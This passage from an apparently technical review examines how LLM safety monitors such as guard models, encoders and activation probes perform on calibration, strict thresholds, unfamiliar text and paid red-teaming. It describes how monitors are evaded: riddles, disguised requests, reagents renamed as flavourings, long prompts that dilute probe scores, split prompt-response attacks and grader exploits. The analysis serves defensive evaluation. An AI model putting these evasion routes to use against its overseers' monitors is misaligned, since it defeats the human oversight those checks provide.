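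Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, made the first broad measurements of guard models' calibration, testing nine models on 12 datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Llama Guard, WildGuard and others gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

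The team also tried temperature scaling, choosing each guard's temperature on XSTest and using it on all the datasets. For the original Llama Guard, this cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on XSTest from 20.5% to 9.4%, but the average ECE on the other six prompt sets fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%. MD-Judge's average ECE on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. A temperature that improves calibration on the data used to choose it can therefore do little on other data.

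Their F1 of 92.8% and ECE of 34.9% for WildGuard on jailbreak prompts are hard to reconcile. An F1 that high means at most 13% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. Either WildGuard was also underconfident on many of these prompts, or one of the figures is wrong.

More recent guards are still poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guards on public test sets. The table shows five of them. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a guard ranks examples. Log loss, the average cross-entropy, penalises confident mistakes heavily.

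| Guard | AUPRC | F1 | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 94.1 | 82.8 | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| WildGuard | 92.7 | 84.8 | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7 | 84.9 | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 87.3 | 78.1 | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84.1 | 75.8 | 12.7% | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard ranked exchanges best but had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five monitors. Llama Guard 3 ranked them much worse but was better calibrated. Llama Guard 4's log loss shows how extreme its mistakes were, since a monitor that gave every exchange a 50% chance of harm would have a log loss of only 0.69.

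Some of this error comes from differences between the guard's policy and the test's labels. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation set but 3.2% on XSTest's responses. If a test's labels are more permissive than the guard's policy, the guard will be confident but marked wrong on every text where they differ.

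Lek and colleagues' LLaDA-Guard is a generative classifier in the statistical sense. It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, first given the label "safe" and then given the label "unsafe". Its logit is the difference between the two log-probabilities. The score therefore draws on many words instead of a single verdict token, which may explain its better calibration. But the guards also differ in base model and training data, and when the team ran LLaDA-Guard's weights with an ordinary verdict, they compared only AUPRC and F1, not calibration.

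Training can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to be less sensitive to wording cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard models by 35% to 40%. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 still had an ECE of at least 22.9% on BeaverTails. For the original version on that test set, Liu, Huang and colleagues found an ECE of 32.3%, while Lek and colleagues found 26.6%.

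Monitors that return a graded score without writing a verdict can do better. Na's ResponseGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, and rescaling its scores with a single temperature reduced this to 1.5%. The 1.5% is a best case if Na chose the temperature on the test data. Setting aside the half of the cases ResponseGuard was least confident about reduced its error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. Na credits this to calibration, but which cases are set aside depends only on how they rank by confidence, so the result would be the same at any temperature.

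Very few calibration measurements exist for activation probes. Chen's comparison of monitor types calls them uncalibrated but gives no ECE for them. In theory, when a linear probe has finished training with cross-entropy, its average predicted probability on the training data equals the share of harmful examples there, provided that its constant term isn't regularised. The two can differ on other data, and taking the highest score over many tokens would push the final score upwards. Developers who set a probe's threshold directly on harmless traffic don't need its scores to be probabilities.

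### Recall at a 1% false-positive rate

Na found that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful exchanges and GuardReasoner caught 10.1%, although their average F1 scores were only about a point apart. LeanGuard's score was the probability from its output layer, and GuardReasoner's was the probability of the word "harmful" in the verdict it gave after reasoning. Na points out that rescaling the scores couldn't close the gap in recall, because recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how the scores rank the exchanges.

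In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues at Apple found the same pattern in a more direct comparison. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GuardReasoner's training data. At a 1% false-positive rate, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first. Reasoning raised accuracy at the default threshold, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the version that does worse under a strict limit on false positives.

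Na found no such gain in F1 from reasoning. The results may differ because the two studies removed reasoning in different ways. Na trained a separate model to give only verdicts, while Chegini and colleagues seem to have switched reasoning off in a model trained to reason.

Reasoning lowers recall at a strict threshold because it pushes scores towards 0 and 1. In Na's later study of guards for text and images, 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at one end or the other. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 7% of harmless exchanges, and nearly all its flags, right and wrong, have scores above 0.99. To bring the false-positive rate down to 1%, the operator has to separate the right flags from the wrong ones using tiny differences between scores above 0.99. If those differences were unrelated to whether a flag was right, cutting the false-positive rate to a seventh would also cut recall to about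 a seventh.

The table compares this worst-case assumption with Chegini and colleagues' results for the fine-tuned model when it reasoned. The random-order column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Test set | Default false-positive rate | Default recall | Recall at 1% if flags were in random order | Actual recall at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 6.7% | 88.4% | 13% | 27.3% |
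| WildGuardTest, prompts | 7.9% | 88.3% | 11% | 23.7% |
| BeaverTails | 14.3% | 71.0% | 5% | 8.4% |
| XSTest, responses | 17.9% | 97.4% | 5% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench, responses | 44.1% | 89.0% | 2% | 0.0% |

On the first three sets, the scores still helped somewhat to tell harmful texts from harmless ones among those flagged. On the last two, harmless responses got the highest scores. A 1% limit on the false-alarm rate allows only three false alarms on HarmBench, so a few mislabelled responses could bring recall to zero. But a 5% limit allows 16, and recall was still only 0.4%.

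Chegini and colleagues stopped the model's reasoning after each token and read off the verdict it would have given. For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The average probability across all false positives also rose steadily. Some rise was inevitable because the team had selected cases that ended in a wrong "unsafe" verdict, but this selection doesn't explain why the probabilities ended near certainty.

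Much of the loss in recall may come from training on reasoning rather than from reasoning itself. Chegini and colleagues report that fine-tuning lowered the Llama model's recall at 1% by 15.7% with reasoning and raised it by 8.2% without. If these are percentage points, the original model scored about 29.5% with reasoning and 31.8% without, a gap of only about two points. GuardReasoner's data may encourage overconfidence, because every example rationale justifies an answer that was already known.

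### Whether the verdict token is a fair score

The easiest score to get from a reasoning guard is the probability of its verdict token, which reflects only one chain of reasoning. Na's comparison is therefore fair to GuardReasoner as people would normally run it, but it doesn't show the best ranking the guard could produce.

Averaging several chains instead might not help much, because Na found that two chains from the guard for text and images agreed on 97.5% of text inputs, which would leave most averages at 0 or 1. The benefit depends on how often the chains disagree on harmless exchanges that the guard wrongly flags, and Na's figure doesn't separate out those exchanges.

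Asking the model to state its confidence is no better. Chegini and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B, a general-purpose reasoning model, by comparing recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Score | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence stated in words | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning improved the stated confidence, but the verdict token was still slightly better. On several test sets, no usable threshold met the 1% limit, probably because stated scores often tie.

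Changing the instruction helped more. With a prompt to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, QwQ-32B's recall on ToxicChat when it reasoned first rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. Answering directly, without reasoning, still generally worked better.

Reasoning can also help at a strict threshold. On CovidQA, where the task is to spot answers that the source text doesn't support, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of them at a 1% false-positive rate with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, its false-positive rate was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so the stricter threshold had few confident mistakes to remove. Averaging its scores with and without reasoning raised recall to 79.2% and needs only one extra short answer per case. This average was tested on unsupported answers, not on harmful content.

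Extreme scores matter little if the monitor's false-positive rate is already within the operator's limit. The AILuminate judge in the PwC study flagged only 1.4% of harmless exchanges, so an operator who could accept that rate would not need to rank its flags. Most guard models tested so far have far higher false-positive rates, so a graded score matters for them.

An operator can also get a graded score from a second model. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains models to predict whether a guard's verdict is right. On datasets held out from training, these models' scores separated right from wrong verdicts well, even for a strong guard whose verdicts the models could do little to improve.

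### Why thresholds don't transfer

Some monitors have no usable threshold. The judge of overall intent in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, for example, could not meet the 10% cap on false positives among harmless injection transcripts. Another monitor, prompted for the probability that the user's and tools' messages served a harmful goal, flagged at least 86% of those transcripts at any threshold that flagged anything. Recalibration wouldn't help either monitor, because so many harmless transcripts were tied at the top score.

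Even when a suitable threshold exists, finding it accurately requires enough data. Gemma 4's timing score on decomposition attacks fell by about 0.12 when Pramod and colleagues chose thresholds on separate harmless transcripts, but they had set aside only about 58 of them, a tenth of the total. A threshold that flags 10% of such a small sample could easily flag anywhere from 2% to 18% of harmless transcripts in general. Threshold errors affect timing more than recall because a small change in the threshold can move the first flag to a different message even if the monitor still flags the transcript.

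An operator needs far more data to set a strict threshold than a lenient one. To set a threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with a standard error of a fifth of that rate, the operator needs about 25,000 harmless exchanges.

A larger sample doesn't help if the new text is different. *Do Encoders Suffice?* set the thresholds for its two encoders on validation data. In the final test, about 4.8% of exchanges were harmful, but Ettin-400M flagged 13.4%, while Ettin-150M flagged 4.8%. The paper says the encoders' calibration is more stable than the judges', but its evidence is how often each monitor flagged exchanges, which doesn't measure calibration. It also searched only thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9, and a monitor with extreme scores may need one above 0.99 to meet a strict limit.

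Changing the policy can alter the order of the scores as well as the right cut-off. *FlexGuard* (2026) found that existing guards did much worse when the required strictness changed, even with a threshold tuned for each level. Tuning would have fixed this if stricter policies only required a lower cut-off on the same scale. The FlexGuard model is trained to return a risk score from 0 to 100 that reflects severity, so that an operator can choose a cut-off for each policy.

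A threshold can also fail when the monitor checks the same reply repeatedly. Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence with a threshold of 0.5. It stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance were 2% per check and errors were independent, a harmless answer of 15 sentences would have a 26% chance of being cut off. The operator should therefore choose the threshold using the highest score each harmless answer reaches, not the score of the finished answer.

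Training a guard to be better calibrated may help its threshold transfer to new kinds of input. *UniGuard* (2026) adds a penalty for poor calibration during training and uses the guard's verdict only when its confidence passes a threshold chosen on development data. On three kinds of input not seen in training, including agent transcripts, the guard's confidence passed the threshold in 73% to 78% of cases. Without the penalty, far fewer cases passed, though the guard's F1 on those was high. These results do not show that the false-positive rate stayed the same on the new inputs.

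The most dependable approach is to set the threshold on the service's own recent traffic and check it again whenever the monitor, the watched model or the users change. If harm is rare enough, the operator doesn't need labels to estimate the false-positive rate. With one harmful exchange in 10,000, a threshold that flags 0.1% of all traffic has a false-positive rate between 0.09% and 0.1%. Recall is harder to check because the same traffic contains too few harmful exchanges.

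## How monitors hold up on unfamiliar text and under attack

Every kind of monitor can do worse on text unlike its training data, but how much worse depends on how the text differs. A probe that does reasonably well on short requests can miss nearly every attack inside a long prompt, and some guard models change their verdicts when the prompt also contains retrieved documents. Attackers who adjust to a monitor's responses are a harder test. The best evidence on these attacks comes from Anthropic's own red-teaming, in which testers found 21 serious failures across four systems, too few to show that any one system is safer than another.

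### Google DeepMind's test on cyberattack requests

Kramár and colleagues compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with prompted judges built on three Gemini models. The probes' training set had 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 ordinary prompts and only 41 multi-turn attacks. The nine test sets all differ from the training data in some way, and they fall into three groups:

- Ordinary traffic consists of short coding prompts, and similar prompts padded to great length with whole code repositories.
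- Harmless security questions look like attacks but aren't, and come as single prompts or as conversations.
- Attacks include short requests chosen by experts, requests inside long code, conversations that gradually turn malicious, short requests altered with published jailbreaks, and a red-teaming set of disguised requests.

The team scored each monitor with weights of 50, 2 and 5 for errors on the three groups. The published scores match this formula, in which each rate is the average over the test sets in its group:

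error = (50 × false positives on ordinary traffic + 2 × false positives on security questions + 5 × misses) / 57.

For the Gemini 2.5 Flash judge, the three averages are 0.5%, 16.9% and 11.5%, which gives 2.04%. The table shows the three judges and three of the probes. The selected probe is the rolling-window design the team used in its cascade.

| Test set | Flash judge | Pro judge | Flash Lite judge | Selected probe | Attention probe | Averaged linear probe |
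|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless text flagged* | | | | | | |
| Short ordinary prompts | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Single security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 11.4% |
| Security conversations | 19.7% | 13.1% | 14.8% | 11.5% | 3.3% | 8.2% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 13.7% |
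| Long-context attacks | 6.1% | 13.4% | 55.4% | 3.0% | 87.9% | 99.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 13.5% | 20.8% | 27.4% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 63.3% |
| Published jailbreaks | 8.7% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Red-teaming set | 20.6% | 33.9% | 41.8% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 47.6% |
| **Weighted error** | **2.04%** | **2.21%** | **3.71%** | **2.64%** | **3.53%** | **6.18%** |

The selected probe and the Flash judge missed the same share of short attacks, so the other rows show how each performed when the attacks changed. The probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as the judge and about twice as many disguised requests, but fewer published jailbreaks. It also missed fewer long-context attacks, but the difference could be due to chance, since the probe missed 7 of 231 and the judge missed 14.

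Long prompts defeated the two simpler probes because harmless text dilutes their pooled scores. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of attacks in such prompts. The Flash Lite judge missed more than half of them even though it doesn't pool scores this way, so probes are not the only monitors that long prompts can defeat.

A single weighted score can hide a failure as complete as the linear probe's. Missing every long-context attack adds only 1.75 percentage points to the weighted error, the same as flagging another 2% of ordinary traffic. An operator who expects attackers to use long prompts should look at the long-context row instead of the total.

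The paper's text also contradicts its table. One version of the rolling-window probe, which takes the highest score for each set of attention weights, outperforms all the language models according to the text, but the table lists its error as 2.50%, higher than that of both Flash and Pro. The ranking also depends on how heavily misses are weighted. In an earlier version of the analysis, the team gave misses a weight of 1, and the selected design had an error of 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The team had set the probe's threshold to suit that weight, whereas the judges have no threshold to adjust. At that threshold, the probe missed 70% of the red-teaming set. The team later raised the weight to 5 because miss rates were so high.

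These results cover only what users send. They don't show how well either kind of monitor would judge a model's responses.

### Probes tested on sources they never saw

Better pooling may not help with other changes in the text. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that estimate a language model's uncertainty, leaving out one dataset at a time. It found that different designs were almost equally robust, apart from linear probes fitted with certain methods.

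Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used the same approach to test probes that detect malicious prompts. The benchmark combined 105,000 texts from 17 sources, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, emails and ordinary questions. In the usual test, on new texts from the sources it was trained on, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin tested the probe on each source in turn after training it on the other 16, the AUROC over all the results was 0.912. For probes on three other models, the AUROC fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

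The usual test is too easy because a probe can learn to recognise a text's source instead of detecting harm. Six of the sources contain only malicious texts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe that recognises the style of a collection of office emails can label every email in it correctly. A classifier that used the same activations to guess a text's source was right 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as removing the directions in the activations that best identify the source. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7 points.

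Part of the drop in AUROC may come from how Fomin combined the results. Each source had a separately trained probe, so a score of 0.8 from one may not mean the same as 0.8 from another. But accuracy on individual sources also fell, by as much as 25 points.

Results for individual sources were also hard to predict. The probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 91% of the harmful requests in one collection and 43% in another. It caught 99% of the malicious instructions in one set of tool outputs, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none. A developer who moves a probe to a different monitored model can't assume that it will do well on the same sources.

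### Three kinds of monitor on the same unfamiliar text

Fomin also ran an encoder, a guard model and a prompted judge on the benchmark. Of these studies, Fomin's comes closest to testing all the main kinds of monitor on the same unfamiliar text. The table shows what share of each type of text each monitor flagged. The probe had not trained on the source being tested, and its threshold was 0.9.

| Type of text | PromptGuard 2 (encoder) | Llama Guard (guard model) | Llama 3.1 8B (prompted judge) | Probe on Llama 3.1 8B |
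|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in emails and documents | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Instructions hidden in tool outputs | – | – | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
| Harmless text | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

No monitor performed best throughout, mostly because developers built them for different purposes. Llama Guard is meant to detect harmful content, so it flags a request for a weapon but not an email that tells an agent to forward someone's messages. PromptGuard 2 is meant to detect attempts to manipulate a model, which don't include plainly worded harmful requests. It also flagged harmless text far less often than the others, so a lower threshold might have raised its recall.

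The probe had an advantage because it trained on the other 16 sources, some of which contained similar attacks. Fomin measured this advantage by leaving a whole category out of training. Accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, but accuracy on hidden instructions barely changed.

On a smaller set of hidden instructions and harmless prompts, the judge caught between 11% and 93% of the attacks, depending on which of four versions of its own prompt it was given. With the version that caught 93%, it also flagged 19% of the harmless prompts. With three worked examples in its prompt, the judge caught 46% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68% at the same rate. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and a larger one might have done better.

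### Encoders on new sources

Alderete and colleagues' encoder did much worse on synthetic jailbreaks than on prompts from its training source. Encoders trained on more varied data have held up better. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained two older encoders, BERT and DeBERTa, on 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts, then tested them on held-out prompts from those collections and on nine new collections. The table's false-positive rates are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

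| Monitor | Recall, familiar sources | Recall, new sources | False positives, familiar sources | False positives, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (encoder) | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| BERT (encoder) | 91.7% | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (guard model) | 91.6% | 94.4% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 (guard model) | 73.3% | 49.7% | 0.8% | 2.2% |

DeBERTa's precision fell from 98% on familiar prompts to 53% on new ones, partly because attacks made up 16% of the familiar prompts but only 3.5% of the new ones. If recall and the false-positive rate had stayed the same, this difference would have lowered precision to about 89%. The rest of the fall comes mainly from a sevenfold rise in the false-positive rate.

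The new prompts also seem to have been harder. The two guard models' false-positive rates nearly tripled as well, although the team hadn't trained them on either group of sources. On the new sources, DeBERTa caught almost as many attacks as Granite Guardian, an 8-billion-parameter model, with fewer false alarms. Zizzo and colleagues conclude that either public data represent jailbreaks well enough for simple classifiers to compete, or the data aren't varied enough to show an advantage for language models. The new sources contained only 376 attacks, many of them well-known jailbreak prompts, so these results can't show which explanation is right.

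Encoders from other developers did worse in Fomin's test. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4% of harmless texts but caught only 8% of hidden instructions. Deepset's caught nearly all of them but flagged 82% of harmless texts. Both detectors start from the same DeBERTa model, so the difference must come mainly from training data and thresholds. Na found that LeanGuard tolerates mislabelled training examples, but this doesn't show how it handles unfamiliar text, because the test texts in that experiment stayed the same.

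### Guard models when the context changes

Guard models can misjudge familiar requests when the surrounding text is unfamiliar. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested them on prompts that include retrieved documents, as in many search and question-answering systems. Adding the documents changed 3% to 24% of verdicts on user requests, depending on the guard, and on average 72% of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often. Two guards built on OpenAI's gpt-oss models changed their verdicts on requests less often, but the smaller one changed its verdicts on responses more often than any other guard.

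Young found that certain prompts made some guard models answer the user instead of giving a verdict. This can happen because a guard model writes text and began as a general-purpose assistant. An encoder or probe can't fail this way because it outputs only a score, though that score can be wrong. An operator can reduce the risk by treating any output other than a valid verdict as a flag.

Training on many kinds of attack helps monitors catch new ones. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of Anthropic's monitors, which were fine-tuned language models, on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training data. With the monitors, the model refused more than 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% without them. The team chose the monitors' thresholds using a larger dataset that included these attempts, so the thresholds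 may fit this test slightly too well.

### DeepMind's red-teaming set

Fixed test sets don't show how well monitors work against an attacker who learns from failed attempts. This limit also applies to the set that Kramár and colleagues call "adaptive red teaming". Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised each of its 431 attack requests once, without seeing how the monitors responded. A second model then checked that the answer to the disguised request was still harmful, since a rewrite could make a request harmless.

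The three judges missed 21% to 42% of these requests. The probes that flagged fewer than 2% of long ordinary prompts missed 23% to 51%. The best of those probes was close to the best judge, while the selected probe did about as badly as Flash Lite. One other probe missed only 4%, but it flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts.

The team had first let the attacking model try ten times and learn from each result. This worked no better than ten independent first attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in T attempts is

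1 − (1 − p)^T.

With p = 20%, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time if every request were equally easy to disguise. If a fifth of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, ten attempts would do no better than one. The true figure lies between these extremes, so the miss rate for a single attempt can greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker. That rate also doesn't show that monitors withstand attackers who adapt, because a person or a stronger model might learn more from failure than this attacker did.

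Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Other researchers have found that most published defences fail against attacks tailored to them.

### Why a monitor should see the prompt and response together

Anthropic's first monitors used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Cunningham and colleagues found that an attacker could exploit this arrangement by spreading a harmful request through a prompt so that no part of it looked harmful, or by getting the model to respond in terms that made sense only alongside the prompt.

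Better thresholds can't fully solve this. Suppose a response R is harmful after prompt A but harmless after prompt B, and A can also lead to harmless responses. Classifiers that check prompts and responses separately can catch the harmful exchange only by flagging every use of A or every appearance of R, and either rule causes false alarms. An exchange classifier can flag A and R only when they occur together. It can also use the response to detect a disguised request, because the model often has to put the pieces back together when it responds.

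Disguises can make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 32% and 49% under two attacks that used disguises. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

In red-teaming, testers found serious failures about half as often with the exchange classifier as with the two separate ones. But the new system also used a larger model to read responses and protected a different version of Claude, so the improvement may not come entirely from reading both sides of the exchange together.

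### Anthropic's four rounds of red-teaming

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack its monitors. In the first programme, which Sharma and colleagues describe, about 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No single method they submitted got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype they attacked refused 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for real use.

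Cunningham and colleagues then tested four more practical systems with eight questions. They counted a serious failure when a single method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of them. The last column is calculated from the reported counts.

| System | Watched model | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per 100,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
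| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Cascade of two language models | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The intervals assume that failures are independent and equally likely on every attempt. The number of failures then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of seeing k failures when the expected number is m is

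e^(−m) × m^k / k!.

The last system failed once in 198,000 attempts (k = 1). The upper limit is 5.57 expected failures, or 2.8 per 100,000 attempts, because an expected number that high would produce one failure or none only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.025 expected failures, which would produce at least one failure 2.5% of the time.

### Which differences the counts support

Cunningham and colleagues describe the last system as the most robust of the four. It has the lowest failure rate, but all the intervals overlap widely, so a direct comparison with the first system is more informative. The two systems had 14 failures in total, and the last system had one of them while receiving 22% of the attempts. If the two were equally robust, the last system would have one failure or none about 15% of the time. Given these counts, the first system's failure rate could be anywhere from about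 half to more than 150 times that of the last.

The other comparisons with the first system are also inconclusive. If the systems were equally robust, a result at least as favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time, and one at least as favourable to the cascade of language models about 11% of the time. Together, the three later systems had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. A result at least that favourable would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time, or 9% if we also count equally surprising results in the other direction. This is moderate evidence that the later systems are better as a group.

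The main comparison, between the first and last systems, did not reach statistical significance. The difference would just have reached the 5% level if testers had made three times as many attempts on the last system and found failures at the same rate.

The true uncertainty is larger than calculated here, because attempts aren't independent. One tester may submit thousands of similar prompts, and one successful method can lead to others. The last round's 198,000 attempts took an estimated 1,736 hours, or one attempt every 32 seconds, so many were probably automated or minor variations on earlier ones. More automation could lower the failure rate per attempt even if the monitor were no better.

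The conditions also changed between rounds. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with their grading criteria. These changes should have helped or motivated attackers. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for methods that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting partial successes. The monitored model changed too. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to matter little because the classifiers accounted for most of the protection in earlier tests, but a newer model may also refuse more attacks on its own.

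The time needed to find a failure is also hard to compare across systems. The last system's only failure took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest failure in any other system. But the quickest of 13 failures would tend to come sooner than a single failure even if the systems were equally strong.

The paid programmes also missed some attacks. No paid tester found a method that got all eight questions answered on the cascade of two language models, but outside experts did, using considerable effort and automated tools. The paid testers also found no such method for the last system in the time they spent, but one may still exist.

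Grading mistakes also affect the counts. In the first programme, Sharma and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring reports came from exploiting the automatic grader, either by asking a harmless version of the question or by producing very long answers. Another apparent success came from a software fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the monitor had correctly flagged the output.

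### The missing comparison

None of these studies tested an encoder classifier, a generative monitor and a probe against the same adaptive attacker. Fomin tested all three kinds, but only on fixed texts. Kramár and colleagues left out encoders and didn't adapt their disguises to the monitors. In Cunningham and colleagues' red-teaming, a language model always backed up the probe, so the results don't show how long the probe would withstand attack alone.

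To fill this gap fairly, researchers would need to protect the same model with each monitor in turn, at the same false-positive rate, and give separate teams of similar skill the same time to attack each one. The teams would also need the same feedback, because an attacker who sees a monitor's scores can adjust faster than one who sees only that a reply was blocked. Attacking all three monitors with the same finished set of prompts wouldn't be enough. If an attacker had developed those prompts against a guard model, they would exploit that guard's weaknesses and make the encoder and probe look stronger. The test would also need to be large. At the rate suggested by the Anthropic results, about one serious failure per 100,000 attempts, even several hundred thousand attempts per monitor may not reveal a difference between them.

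## Whether a monitor must be as capable as the model it watches

Most monitors are much less capable than the models they watch. Whether this is safe depends on the kind of harm. A weaker monitor can do well when the harm is visible in the text, and companies already rely on weaker monitors to catch such harm. They do worse when the harmful part is in a very long text or emerges over a conversation. If recognising the harm takes expert judgement, even a monitor more capable than the watched model may fail, though the evidence for this is thin and indirect.

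### The argument for an equally capable monitor

The argument has two premises:

1. A monitor can recognise some harmful outputs only by understanding them, which means working out what would happen if someone used them.
2. A monitor that is less capable than the watched model can't understand everything the model can write.

The conclusion is that a weaker monitor will miss some harmful outputs.

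Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the first premise with a user who asks, in a riddle, how to make "winter's breath". The clues point to hydrochloric acid, and the model replies in the same coded language. None of the words are alarming, so the monitor has to solve the riddle to recognize the request. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, imagine another case, a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client.

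The second premise is close to a definition of "less capable", but the conclusion follows from the two premises only if some of the outputs that the monitor can't understand are harmful. A small monitor may be unable to follow an advanced mathematical proof, but few proofs are harmful. The conclusion is also a weak claim, because every monitor misses some harm. It becomes worrying if users can steer the model towards outputs that the monitor can't follow, as the riddle is meant to do.

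Using a monitor as capable as the watched model has its own problems. Kramár and colleagues note that it could double the cost of the service. Ball and colleagues add that developers would have to make sure the monitor itself was safe, and ask why an operator with such a monitor would still need the original model. One answer is that a model can be a useful check on itself, because a jailbreak that gets it to answer a request may not work on a second copy that only has to classify the request. In their tests, Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the watched model and one of the judges.

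### Why a weaker monitor might be enough

Recognising something is often easier than producing it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a moment. Writing working instructions for a nerve agent takes expert knowledge of chemistry, while a monitor only has to notice that a text gives such instructions, not check that they work. However, a programmer can hide a security flaw in a large program more easily than a reviewer can find it.

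A monitor can also specialise. The watched model has to handle law, poetry and programming, whereas Anthropic trained its monitors on synthetic exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small model can be good at one such task even if it is far behind the watched model at everything else. Attackers can try to move an exchange outside the monitor's specialty by changing the vocabulary. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, some attackers got the model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings.

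A probe uses the watched model's own processing. If the model has solved a riddle to answer it, its activations probably reflect the solution, and even a tiny probe may detect it. The probe can then benefit from each improvement in the watched model. In Oldfield and colleagues' experiment, a second reading by the same model was nearly as informative as the original run, so access to a model that can interpret the text matters most.

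A probe learns from labelled examples which activations indicate harm. If neither people nor other models can tell which examples are harmful, developers can't train a probe to detect that harm. Encoder classifiers and guard models have the same limit.

### What the filtering theorem rules out

Ball and colleagues proved a version of the capability argument for prompt filters, assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut. Cryptographers have had a candidate since 1996, but nobody has proved that it has no shortcut.

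The theorem starts with any source of harmless prompts, provided that it can produce a great many different ones. If time-lock puzzles exist, there is also a language model and a source of adversarial prompts for which all of the following are true:

- The adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful outputs.
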